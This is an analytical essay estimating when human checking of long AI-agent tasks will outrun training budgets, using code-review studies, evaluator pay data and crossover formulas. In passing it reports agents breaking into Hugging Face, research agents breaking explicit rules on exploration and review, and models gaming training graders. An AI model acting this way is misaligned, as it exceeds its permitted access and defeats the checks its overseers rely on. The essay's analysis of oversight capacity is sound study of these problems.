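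Ten people could review the record in under two weeks, but no single person would have seen all of it. Pilditch and colleagues point out that reviewers have to connect events at distant points in a transcript, which requires subject expertise that few people have. An agent's decision on the second day to drop some data may look suspicious only to someone who has seen the results table from the fifth day.

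The run came from the project in which agents attempted the questions from two unpublished papers and the people who wrote those papers rejected the attempts. It shows what people can learn from an agent's logs that they can't learn from its result. Peter Kirgis and his co-authors, who call these tests "shadow evaluations" in AI as Normal Technology, spent more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong.

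The agents proposed some directions that the expert reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them based on low-quality or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. They broke explicit rules about how long to spend exploring and how often to ask for an AI review. When the AI reviewers raised problems, including many that the human experts later raised too, the agents responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model calls unspent.

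A trainer who saw only the two rejections would have known that the papers were bad, but not that an agent had given up a promising idea for a poor reason, which is the part of its behaviour most worth correcting.

Even a hundred hours of reading at 240 words a minute covers only about 1.9 million tokens, or 15% of this one run, and the team had two runs to examine. The readers also did not fully agree about what they had found. Some co-authors think the agents lacked creativity, while others think the agents got stuck on early conclusions and could not use feedback.

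The human experts had spent months on the same questions. If that means two to six months of full-time work, spending a little over 50 hours to check each run gives a checking ratio, r, of about 0.05 to 0.15. Reading the 13 million tokens once would raise it to between 0.7 and 2.

The lower range could be wrong in either direction. The team wanted to explain the failures as well as score them, which probably took longer than a trainer would need. But the agents never produced acceptable work, so crediting them with a task several months long is generous. The reviewers had also already spent months on the exact question, and no count of review hours includes that time. A laboratory that trains agents on new research problems will rarely have evaluators who have already solved them.

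People who read only part of an agent's work have to choose which part, and they increasingly leave that choice to other AI systems. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three outside researchers investigated the incident, with six days on site. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Routine checks during training are unlikely to be more thorough than this inquiry, which concerned a serious security breach and had capable investigators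 and plenty of public attention.

### What happened to code review

Software companies have already had a milder version of the same problem. Developers propose changes to a shared codebase as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before merging. AI has made pull requests much quicker to write.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed data. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company, whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The paper estimates AI's effect on output by comparing the change in each developer's monthly pull requests after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. For code review, it reports company-wide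 trends, which are weaker evidence about causes.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Review changed along with them:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers who review | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
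| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

If the total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the share with a human comment fell from 39% to 21%, the number with a human comment grew by a factor of about 1.7, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. Careful review seems to have grown with the number of people available to do it, and the rest of the new code was approved without comment, reviewed by an AI, or both.

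Pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. The study doesn't give a value for r, because it records elapsed time and not the hours reviewers worked. A reviewer might have spent the extra time reading, or in meetings while the request waited.

These data can't give a reliable estimate of α. When developers took up AI, the average size of their pull requests rose by about 37% and the average review time by about 12%. Dividing the logarithms gives an exponent of 0.35, but this uses lines of code in place of hours of work, and elapsed time in place of effort. Reviewers were also becoming less thorough over the same period, so the exponent could be below 1 entirely because people were checking less.

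It is unclear whether the thinner review did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that their measures don't capture maintainability or defects that nobody has fixed yet. Much of the earlier human review may also have found little. The company is an unusually favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new repositories, so its increase in output is probably larger than most.

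A second study also found slower review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes work by Harvard researchers Fiona Chen and James Stratton, in which AI increased the amount of code by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, reviewers left 35% more comments on each, and the proportion of employees doing reviews rose by 14%. The study found no statistically significant rise in completed software. The review times are again in elapsed days, so they show a queue forming but don't measure how much work each review takes.

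OpenAI researchers interviewed for the company's November 2026 report said that its own agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone scales it up, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

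The report does not give reviewing hours, but the amount of agent activity shows how little time there is to check it. Each researcher runs 5.7 agent workdays per day, or about 46 hours of activity at eight hours to a workday. A researcher who spent two hours a day checking would have less than three minutes for each hour of agent activity. Presumably most of this activity gets no human check, and researchers concentrate on the results they plan to build on.

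### Is checking easier than doing?

A common reason for optimism is that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei called this the "asymmetry of verification" in an influential 2025 essay. For example, a sudoku may take half an hour to solve, but anyone can check the solution in a minute or two. If long tasks were like this, r would be tiny and would shrink further as tasks got longer.

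People can check the results of some long software tasks without reading all the code. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a project in which coding agents rebuilt STAR, a program that matches fragments of genetic sequence to their places in a genome. The original has more than 20,000 lines of code. To check the new version, the team ran both programs on 10,000 short sequences from yeast cells and compared the outputs, which agreed in more than 99.8% of cases.

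The check took little effort because a trusted program already existed to compare against. The two versions disagreed on fewer than 20 sequences in every 10,000, and someone who knows the biology still has to decide whether that matters. Across the eight projects in the report, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably tell whether their work was scientifically correct, and much of the human effort moved from writing code to verifying it.

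This kind of check takes even less human time per attempt during training, because agents attempt the same task many times. Suppose a person spends 20 hours writing good tests for an eight-hour task. If the tests then score 1,000 attempts, the human time per attempt is 72 seconds, and r is 0.0025. A developer could spend longer writing tests than the task itself takes and still spend little time per attempt. This saving applies only to outcome checks, because each trajectory is different and reading one does little to speed up reading the next.

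Quick checks also miss part of what people want, which helps explain why the agents METR tested in 2025 did worse under holistic scoring than under automatic tests. In METR's later maintainer study, checking a patch was easier than writing it if the only question was whether it passed the tests, which software could determine in seconds. But about half of the patches that passed were not good enough to use.

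Errors that tests do not catch are fairly easy to construct. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, made 500 small changes to software projects so that the code no longer did what its documentation described. Every change passed the project's existing tests. One kind of change, in a program that scores answers, replaced exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning. The program still ran and printed a score, but the score no longer measured exact matches.

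Human reviewers then looked at written explanations of the changes, with the relevant evidence attached, and after a double review they agreed on 468 of the 500. This suggests that much of the difficulty of checking is in finding where to look. Judging a change is reliably quick once someone has located it, but finding it unprompted in a large codebase, or in a record spread over messages, tool outputs and intermediate files, can take far longer.

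Another reason to doubt that r will stay low is that reviewers can reject bad work faster than they can approve good work. They can reject an attempt after finding one fatal flaw, but to approve it they have to check everything that could be wrong. Suppose an attempt has n fatal flaws scattered at random, and the reviewer works through the record at a steady pace, recognises each flaw on sight and stops at the first. On average they cover 1 / (n + 1) of the record, which is a quarter of it with three flaws, half with one and all of it with none.

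On these assumptions, each check takes four times as long when an agent improves from three flaws per attempt to none, even if the tasks stay the same length. Real reviewers do not read in order, and a trainer may want a finer score than pass or fail. Still, current measurements come from agents that fail often, as in the shadow evaluations, so they may understate how long it will take to check agents that mostly succeed.

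The asymmetry of verification is best assessed separately for each question about a piece of work. It is strong for questions that can be settled with a reference answer, a complete set of tests or a mathematical proof that software can verify. It is weak for questions such as whether an analysis left out inconvenient data, whether a design will be easy to maintain, or whether a research idea deserved more time. Developers already use software to check the first group, so a disproportionate share of the work left for people has a high r.

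### Tasks longer than a day

The timed evidence is too thin to fix α for tasks longer than a working day. The sources discussed here offer the following:

| What people checked | Human time for the task | Time spent checking | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of two AI research runs | Months | Over 100 hours for both | About 0.05 to 0.15, assuming two to six months |
| One of these records, read in full | Months | Nearly 700 hours (calculated) | About 0.7 to 2, on the same assumption |
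| Pull requests at one company | Not recorded | Elapsed time only | None |
| Pull requests in the Harvard study | Not recorded | 7.03 days, rising to 10.48 (elapsed) | None |
| Agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident | No human equivalent | Six days on site | None |

Only the research runs yield a ratio, and they cover a single task length. Estimating an exponent requires tasks of at least two lengths, checked to the same standard by similar people. Comparing the research runs with a review time for a short coding task would mostly reflect the difference between research and coding.

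Arguments from the structure of the work don't settle the value of α. If a reviewer has to go through every part of a job, and a job twice as long has twice as many parts, α is 1. It will be lower if long jobs are repetitive, as in Cursor's three-week migration, or if reviewers can judge the result without knowing how its parts work. It will be higher if reviewers also have to check how the parts fit together.

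That last effect can be large. Suppose each part takes ten minutes to check, and each pair of parts takes one more minute because they might conflict. For n parts the total in minutes is

c = 10n + n(n − 1) / 2

Checking takes 1.8 hours with eight parts and almost 20 hours with 40. The job is five times the size but takes about 11 times as long to check, which corresponds to an α of about 1.5 over that range. Well-organised work avoids most of this extra checking because each part interacts with only a few others, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of parts. But METR counts a task as long only if its parts depend on one another, so the tasks used to measure the time horizon are the most likely to have such dependencies.

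Better measurements are possible, but they would require timing people as they do and check tasks of very different lengths. The hardest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours as of April 2026, and Lee calculates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. At that rate, a study with ten 160-hour tasks and ten eight-hour tasks would cost about $150,000 if one person did each task, three people checked an attempt at it, and each check took a quarter as long as doing the task.

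If checking times for tasks of the same length typically varied by a factor of two, this study would estimate α to within about ±0.2, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.5 from 1. OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents use $23,000 worth of computing in a day. The study would cost about as much as one such researcher's usage for a week, which a large laboratory could afford.

Participants would be harder to find than funding. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks lasting several weeks, since they might have to leave their jobs. He also notes that people may disagree about whether a long piece of work was done well. If they do, researchers can't measure how long reviewers take to reach the right verdict, because there is no agreed verdict, and reviewers who spend longer may only become more confident in their own opinions.

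For now, both numbers have to be assumptions. For trajectory checks, a ratio of 0.25 at one working day is reasonable. It is roughly the geometric mean of 0.075 and 1, the ratios from the research runs if the human work took four months, although that task is much longer than a day's work. An exponent of 1 is the natural default for trajectory checks, because the record of the work tends to grow with the work. Values between 0.5 and 0.75 are plausible for outcome checks and for repetitive jobs.

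The choice of α affects how fast checking time grows. If task length doubles every D months, checking time doubles every D / α months. If D is four, checking time doubles every four months when α is 1 and every eight months when α is 0.5. Over two years, it would grow 64-fold in the first case and eightfold in the second.

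## How much human evaluation training uses and what it costs

The cost of evaluation is the number of judgements, N, times the hours each one takes, c, times the price of an hour, w:

cost = N × c × w

Developers are also limited by the number of people qualified to judge the work, which more spending can increase only slowly. At $100 an hour, $10 million buys 100,000 hours of checking, but only if the developer can find 50 suitable people to work full-time for a year.

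### From InstructGPT to expert contractors

InstructGPT needed very little human time by the standards of agent training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that a contractor ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so the reward model learned from between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Contractors also wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Pairs of contractors agreed about 73% of the time.

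As an illustration, if each ranking took ten minutes, the whole set took 5,500 hours, or three and a half weeks for 40 people. If every response were instead an attempt at an eight-hour task that took two hours to check, evaluating the same dataset would take between 264,000 and 594,000 hours, or three to seven years for the same 40 people.

The evaluators have also become more expensive. AI labs now hire doctors, lawyers and physicists, often through Mercor, a US company that recruits experts to train and test AI models. In the table, Mercor's own pay figures come from Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, and the advertised rates, which Bloomberg reported, come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

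| Work | Dollars an hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 12 to 25 | Mercor's compilation of pay data |
| Average AI trainer | 31 | Mercor's compilation of pay data |
| Average expert at Mercor | 111 | Mercor's website |
| Lawyers | 60 to 150 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Doctors | 110 to 250 | Mercor's advertisements |
| Software engineers | Up to 120 | Advertisements reported by Bloomberg |
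| Condensed matter physicists | 170 | Advertisements reported by Bloomberg |
| Civil rights attorneys | Up to 400 | Advertisements reported by Bloomberg |

Actual pay can be much lower than advertised. Dagens PS mentions a company that offered Swedish-speaking data labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

The developer pays more than the expert receives. Mercor passes on about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises a report in The Information based on a financial document. An expert who earns $111 an hour therefore costs the developer about $170 an hour. At that price, rebuilding the InstructGPT dataset with day-long tasks would cost between $45 million and $101 million.

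The number of available experts is hard to determine. Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors in February 2026, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), which relays Business Insider. By September the company claimed over 100,000 experts. In November its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claimed more than five million who were "getting paid to train frontier AI models". They can't all be in regular work, because Mercor's stated payouts in September, just over $4 million a day, would give each of them about 80 cents a day.

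The payouts are a better guide. At $111 an hour, $4 million a day pays for 36,000 hours of work, or 13 million hours a year, the equivalent of about 6,600 full-time experts. The total supply is larger because Mercor has competitors, including Surge AI, which has hundreds of thousands of gig workers. But Mercor's experts spend much of their time on work other than judging. They write clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answers. Foody says laboratories' demand is three to four times what Mercor can supply. He has an interest in saying so, but the advertised rates also suggest that specialists are scarce.

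### What laboratories spend

No laboratory publishes its spending on human evaluation, and the available figures all cover something broader. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document. About $560 million of that (91%) came from companies that develop foundation models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That sum covers everything those companies bought from Mercor, including new tasks and tests.

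OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on acquiring training data in one year, apparently 2025 or 2026, and expected the amount to fall, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*.

Figures for Anthropic's spending on training environments differ widely. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a website or a code repository, in which an agent attempts tasks and software scores the results. In *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that the company had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives an investor's estimate that Anthropic spends tens of millions a year with vendors of coding and computer-use environments. The first figure is a plan that may have changed,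 and the second covers only some vendors, so both could be accurate.

### Paying once per task

Environments are attractive because the developer pays experts once per task instead of once per attempt, as in the earlier example of tests that score 1,000 attempts. A rubric, which is a list of criteria that an AI judge applies, spreads its cost in the same way. One that takes 40 hours to write and scores 10,000 attempts costs

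40 × 3,600 / 10,000 = 14.4 seconds

of human time per attempt. At $170 an hour, that is $6,800 for the rubric, or 68 cents an attempt. Having a person check each attempt for two hours would cost $3.4 million. Some environments are cheap too. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* gives about $20,000 as the typical one-time price of a simulated website, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.

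The saving depends on the number of attempts, which may be well below 10,000. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task in each training run and five uses of the task in total, which makes 320 attempts. A rubric that takes 40 hours to write then works out to seven and a half minutes of writing time per attempt. Mechanize estimates that the computing for 320 attempts costs $2,400 and argues that this justifies high spending on each task. The company sells environments, so it benefits if laboratories agree. But $2,400 would pay for only 14 hours of an expert's time at $170 an hour, so even a developer that spent as much on writing each task as on running it could not afford a 40-hour rubric for every task.

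Paying per task removes the cost of having people judge each result, and most of the delay, since software can return a score within minutes. Rubrics for longer tasks presumably still take longer to write. But even if the writing time doubled every four months, it would take nine doublings, or three years, to grow from 14 seconds per attempt to two hours.

People also have to maintain the graders. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories, who named models gaming the graders as a top concern and said that preventing it takes extensive iteration. To find out that a model has gamed a rubric, someone often has to read what the agent did. Suppose that for every 10,000 attempts someone reads 50 trajectories, at two hours each, and then spends 20 hours repairing the rubric. Total human time rises from 40 hours to 160, or 58 seconds per attempt, and three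 quarters of it goes to checking and repair. This is still very little time per attempt, but the trajectory checks take longer as tasks get longer.

The interviewees also found it hard to maintain quality while managing a growing number of people who build tasks. Having a second expert review a rubric is worth paying for because a rubric error affects every attempt scored with that rubric, while an error in one person's score affects only one attempt.

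Once a model succeeds at a task every time, it can learn nothing more from it, so the developer needs new and harder tasks, which take more expert time to write. On the success curve used earlier, with β = 0.6, an agent goes from 20% to 80% success on a task in 4.6 doublings of its time horizon, or about 18 months if each doubling takes four months. Training on the task itself would shorten that. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who writes problems for Surge AI, told Fast Company that he had written problems he was sure no model would solve for two years, but the latest ChatGPT answered them in half an hour.

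### Agent workdays and human workdays

Human hours are growing much more slowly than agents' running time, at least inside OpenAI. In October 2026, its agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026). Infobae specifies that the average is per calendar day and that it was 11 times as high as in May. It started at 0.5, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. An elevenfold rise in five months means that running time per researcher doubled about every six weeks.

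An earlier OpenAI figure fits this rate. In mid-August, the company counted 3.1 agent workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation, up from less than one before June. If researchers work five days a week and their agents run all seven, 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day is about 8 per human workday. That is 2.6 times the figure from two months earlier, which is again a doubling about every six weeks.

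Such growth can't continue for long, because computing costs money. The median researcher's usage in October was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up 62% from September, according to OpenAI. Usage also varies widely around the average. By June, the heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*. Some of the running time probably needs little review because the agent is waiting, for example while it monitors a training run.

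Agent workdays come from researchers' everyday work, so they don't directly measure how much evaluation training needs. But they show how quickly the number of long attempts can grow when computing power is the only limit. A training run could produce attempts at a similar rate, and its evaluators would fall behind just as fast.

In the six months covered by the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Such interventions are a kind of feedback, and *Interaction As Intelligence Part2* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, APOLLO, that uses them for training.

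APOLLO lets a person supervise an agent for more than 30 hours without watching every step. The annotator has a page showing the agent's history, terminals and recent file changes, and steps in only when the agent strays from a promising approach. The system holds the annotator's message until the agent's next step, so the agent does not have to wait. Annotators try to give general advice, such as how to learn a data format from the documentation, rather than hand over the finished file. Afterwards, a filter marks the actions that look wrong, and the model trains only on the rest.

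Fu and colleagues used this to train GLM-4.5, an open model, on InnovatorBench, a set of AI research tasks. The trained model did more than 50% better than the untrained one and 28% better than a version trained without human interaction. The second comparison is more informative because it isolates the effect of the human interaction.

Asynchronous supervision reduces the hours per attempt, but a person still has to follow each one. If an annotator checks a 30-hour run for five minutes in every hour, the run takes two and a half hours of human time and costs $425 at $170 an hour. A thousand runs would cost $425,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford, but 100,000 would cost $42.5 million. The method produces examples for the model to imitate, but it does not provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs for every attempt.

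### Values for the projection

The evidence supports a wide range for the evaluation budget. The values below are judgements based on the figures above. They are for one large training run in 2026 and assume that expert time costs $170 an hour.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation budget (B) | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Hours of evaluation | 59,000 | 590,000 | 5.9 million |
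| Full-time evaluators for a year | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Growth of the budget per year | None | 2 times | 4 times |

The low budget suits a developer that relies on automatic tests and spends about as much on human judgement as Wing's estimate implies for environments. The middle budget is a fifth of OpenAI's reported $500 million for training data. That fraction is a guess, but the budget is plausible given that Mercor received $560 million from all its foundation-model customers in half a year. The high budget matches the sum Anthropic reportedly discussed for environments. It would buy nearly half as many expert hours as Mercor currently pays for in a year, so a developer might not find enough qualified people to spend it all.

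The low value for growth reflects OpenAI's expectation that its data costs will fall. The middle value assumes that evaluation remains a constant share of training costs. OpenAI plans to increase its training spending from $32 billion in 2026 to about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast as AI costs*.

The high value is based on Mercor's recent growth but set lower. Mercor's annualised revenue doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the four months to June, which would be eightfold growth over a year. But SemiAnalysis says that Scale AI, once the leading supplier, left a large gap in the market for others to fill, so part of Mercor's growth is business that moved from one supplier to another. Mercor told investors to expect $2.8 billion by the end of the year, which would be a return to roughly doubling every year.

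A larger budget buys proportionally more hours only if pay stays the same. If experts' pay rises by 20% a year, a budget that doubles in a year buys 1.7 times as many hours. Even with constant pay, the hours double every six months at the high growth rate, while the time needed to check one trajectory doubles every four months if α is 1 and time horizons follow their central trend.

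## Calculating when checking exceeds the budget

The cost of checking a training run rises as tasks get longer, and the budget for checking may rise too. If both grow exponentially, a short formula gives the date when the cost will exceed the budget. The dates below are illustrative and depend on the stated assumptions.

### The formula

Let t be the number of months since a starting date, and H₀ the time horizon on that date. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows as

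H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Assume that the developer always trains on tasks about as long as the agent's time horizon. Checking one attempt then takes r × H₀ hours at the start. If the run produces N attempts, and people who cost w an hour check a share p of them, the bill on the starting date is

C₀ = p × N × w × r × H₀

Checking time grows as task length to the power α, so the bill later is

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(αt/D)

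The budget starts at B₀ and doubles every E months:

B(t) = B₀ × 2^(t/E)

Setting C(t) equal to B(t) and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the crossover date, t*:

t* = log₂(B₀/C₀) / (α/D − 1/E)

The numerator is the number of times the bill can double before it reaches today's budget. The denominator is how fast the bill gains on the budget, in doublings per month. If the budget is fixed, 1/E is zero and the formula simplifies to (D/α) × log₂(B₀/C₀).

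A positive t* is not always a crossover date. What it means depends on which side is ahead at the start and which is growing faster:

| | Cost grows faster (α/D > 1/E) | Budget grows faster (α/D < 1/E) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget covers the cost today | Crossover in t* months | No crossover |
| Cost exceeds the budget today | Crossover has already passed, and t* is negative | Crossover has already passed, and the budget catches up in t* months |

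If the two rates are equal, the formula divides by zero, because the ratio of cost to budget never changes.

### A case from spring 2026

This calculation starts in April 2026. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* points out that METR's measurements are noisy at that level. The calculation assumes that r is 0.25, α is 1, an hour of expert time costs $100, and people check all 100,000 attempts the run produces. Each check then takes four hours and costs $400, so C₀ is $40 million.

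A fixed budget of $1 billion is 25 times that, which leaves room for 4.6 doublings. How long those take depends on D, the doubling time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's November update. At that rate the budget lasts 17 months, until September 2027. METR (2026) obtained 196 days, or about seven months, over the full series since 2019. At that rate the budget lasts 33 months, until around the end of 2028. At the central estimate of four months, it lasts 19 months.

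If the budget doubles every year, checking exceeds it after 24 months instead of 17. The same budget growth has a much larger effect at the slower rate (D = 7), where 33 months becomes 78, because the cost of checking grows only 3.3-fold a year and the growing budget offsets much of that.

Starting the calculation from September 2026 gives a rough check on these dates. According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. With H₀ at 40 hours, C₀ is $100 million, and the cost can double 3.3 times before it reaches a $1 billion budget. At D = 3.6 that takes 12 months, which again gives September 2027. At D = 7 it takes 23 months, which gives August 2028, a few months earlier than the calculation from April. The agreement at the faster rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR has few accurately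 timed tasks near either horizon.

The assumptions mostly make the calculated date later. The budget is the high value from the previous section, and the assumed rate of $100 an hour is well below the $170 that a developer probably pays. The number of attempts may also be too low, because 100,000 attempts cover only about 1,600 tasks at the 64 attempts per task that Mechanize assumed.

With a fixed budget and α = 1, it is also possible to leave out the forecast altogether and ask how long a task can be before full checking becomes unaffordable:

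longest affordable task = B₀ / (p × N × w × r)

In the worked case, the limit on task length is 400 hours, or ten working weeks. If checkers are paid $170 an hour, it falls to 235 hours. At that pay, the limit is about 24 hours with the middle budget of $100 million, and under two and a half hours with $10 million. Agents passed the 24-hour length during 2026, so a developer with $100 million would already be past the crossover date if it wanted people to check each of 100,000 attempts at the longest tasks its agents can do.

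For the longest tasks, the supply of evaluators may be a tighter limit than money. When tasks take 400 hours, each check takes 100 hours, so 100,000 checks take 10 million hours. That is about three quarters of the expert time that Mercor pays for in a year, across all its customers and all kinds of work. To finish the checks during a three-month training run, the developer would need about 20,000 full-time evaluators. Leaving w out of C₀ and entering the budget in available hours gives a crossover based on people instead of dollars.

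### What a saving buys

Suppose that a developer finds a way to make checking k times cheaper, by whatever means. With a fixed budget and α = 1, the crossover date moves back by

delay = D × log₂(k)

Halving the cost of checking delays the crossover by one doubling time. A tenfold reduction delays it by 12 months at D = 3.6 and 23 months at D = 7. A second tenfold reduction would add the same delay again, but it is probably much harder to achieve. To delay the crossover by five years at D = 3.6, a developer would need to make checking about 100,000 times cheaper.

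A larger budget works in the same way. Ten times the money delays the crossover by 12 months, and so does cutting the number of attempts to a tenth. For the same reason, large errors in the starting values move the date less than one might expect. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range, but the crossover dates for its two ends are only 13 months apart at D = 3.6.

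Changing a growth rate has a different effect. If α falls from 1 to 0.5, because evaluators find ways to check long work that take less time relative to its length, the 17 months become 33, and every later saving buys twice as many months too. If the budget is also growing, a low enough α removes the crossover entirely. The condition is

α ≤ D / E

For a budget that doubles every year, α would have to be at most 0.3 at D = 3.6, which is lower than any value the evidence on checking time supports. At D = 7 the limit would be 0.58, which is within the range of 0.5 to 0.75 that seems plausible for outcome checks.

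Alternatively, the budget could grow as fast as the cost. With α = 1 and D = 3.6, it would have to grow tenfold every year. The bill of $40 million in April 2026 would be about $4 billion two years later and $41 billion after three. OpenAI plans to spend about $65 billion on all of its training in 2027, so a large laboratory could conceivably pay for two or three years of this growth, but hardly for four, when the bill would exceed $400 billion.

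### Sensitivity to each input

The first table changes one starting value at a time and keeps the rest of the worked case the same. The results are in months, counted from April 2026.

| Starting value | D = 3.6 | D = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 17 | 33 |
| People check 10% of attempts (p = 0.1) | 29 | 56 |
| 1 million attempts | 5 | 9 |
| $170 an hour | 14 | 27 |
| Checking ratio of 0.05 | 25 | 49 |
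| Checking ratio of 1 | 10 | 19 |
| H₀ of 4 hours | 24 | 47 |
| H₀ 33 times shorter (29 minutes) | 35 | 68 |
| Budget of $100 million | 5 | 9 |
| Budget of $10 million | Already passed | Already passed |

The second table varies the growth rates. Growth in the number of attempts, N, adds 1/G to the denominator, where G is N's doubling time. Growth in pay is included in the same way. In the rows with a lower or higher α, r is still 0.25 for a 16-hour task.

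| Growth rate | D = 3.6 | D = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked case | 17 | 33 |
| α = 0.75 | 22 | 43 |
| α = 0.5 | 33 | 65 |
| α = 1.2 | 14 | 27 |
| Budget doubles yearly | 24 | 78 |
| Budget quadruples yearly | 42 | Never |
| Number of attempts doubles yearly | 13 | 21 |
| Attempts and budget both double yearly | 17 | 33 |
| Pay rises 20% a year | 15 | 28 |
| α = 0.5 and budget doubles yearly | 84 | Never |

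Budget growth delays the date when checking exceeds the budget only if the budget grows faster than the number of attempts, N. If both double every year, the date is the same as if neither had grown. Similar growth in both seems likely, since developers that buy more computing power usually want to run more training with it.

The four-hour row uses the 80% horizon that Naam gives for Mythos. For training, the 50% horizon is still the better choice.

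The row with the 29-minute horizon uses Naam's estimate that agents' 80% horizon on real work at OpenAI is 33 times shorter than the benchmarks imply. That adds five doublings, or 18 months at D = 3.6. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a 100-fold difference is only seven doublings.

The delay is probably shorter than eighteen months, though. Total checking time depends on r × H₀, the hours that one check takes. Part of the 33-fold gap comes from METR's use of newcomers' working times. Switching to insiders' times makes H₀ smaller and r larger by the same factor, so each check takes as long as before. Only the remaining gap, a factor of about two to seven, gives evaluators less to check, for a delay of 3 to 10 months.

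If horizons on real work also grow more slowly, that could matter more than the gap itself. The earlier rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates gave a doubling time of about five months for its research tasks. With that doubling time, the worked case gives 23 months even if H₀ is unchanged.

These results all assume that every attempt is as long as the time horizon. If only a tenth are that long and the rest stay at one hour, the starting bill falls from $40 million to $6.25 million, and the crossover comes after 29 months at D = 3.6. Short tasks soon account for almost none of the cost, so the bill then doubles about every 3.6 months, as before.

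### The deadline for a single trajectory

A developer with unlimited money would still face the turnaround limit. Let T be the number of hours that one reviewer can work on a trajectory before the trainer needs the score. Checking outlasts that time after

t_s = (D/α) × log₂(T / (r × H₀))

The budget, the hourly pay, the number of attempts and the spot-check rate do not appear in this formula. Checking fewer trajectories does not make any of them shorter. With a four-hour check in April 2026 and α = 1, the deadlines in months are:

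| When the trainer needs the score | Reviewer's hours | D = 3.6 | D = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a 97-minute training step | 1.6 | Already passed | Already passed |
| Within a working day | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Within a week | 40 | 12 | 23 |
| Within a month | 167 | 19 | 38 |
| Within three months | 500 | 25 | 49 |

The right value of T depends on how the developer uses the score. If the developer uses it directly to update the model, it has to arrive within hours or days, and checking the longest tasks already takes longer than that or soon will. If the score is used to train a reward model, it can arrive weeks later, but the reward model will then have to judge agents with longer time horizons than the one that was scored.

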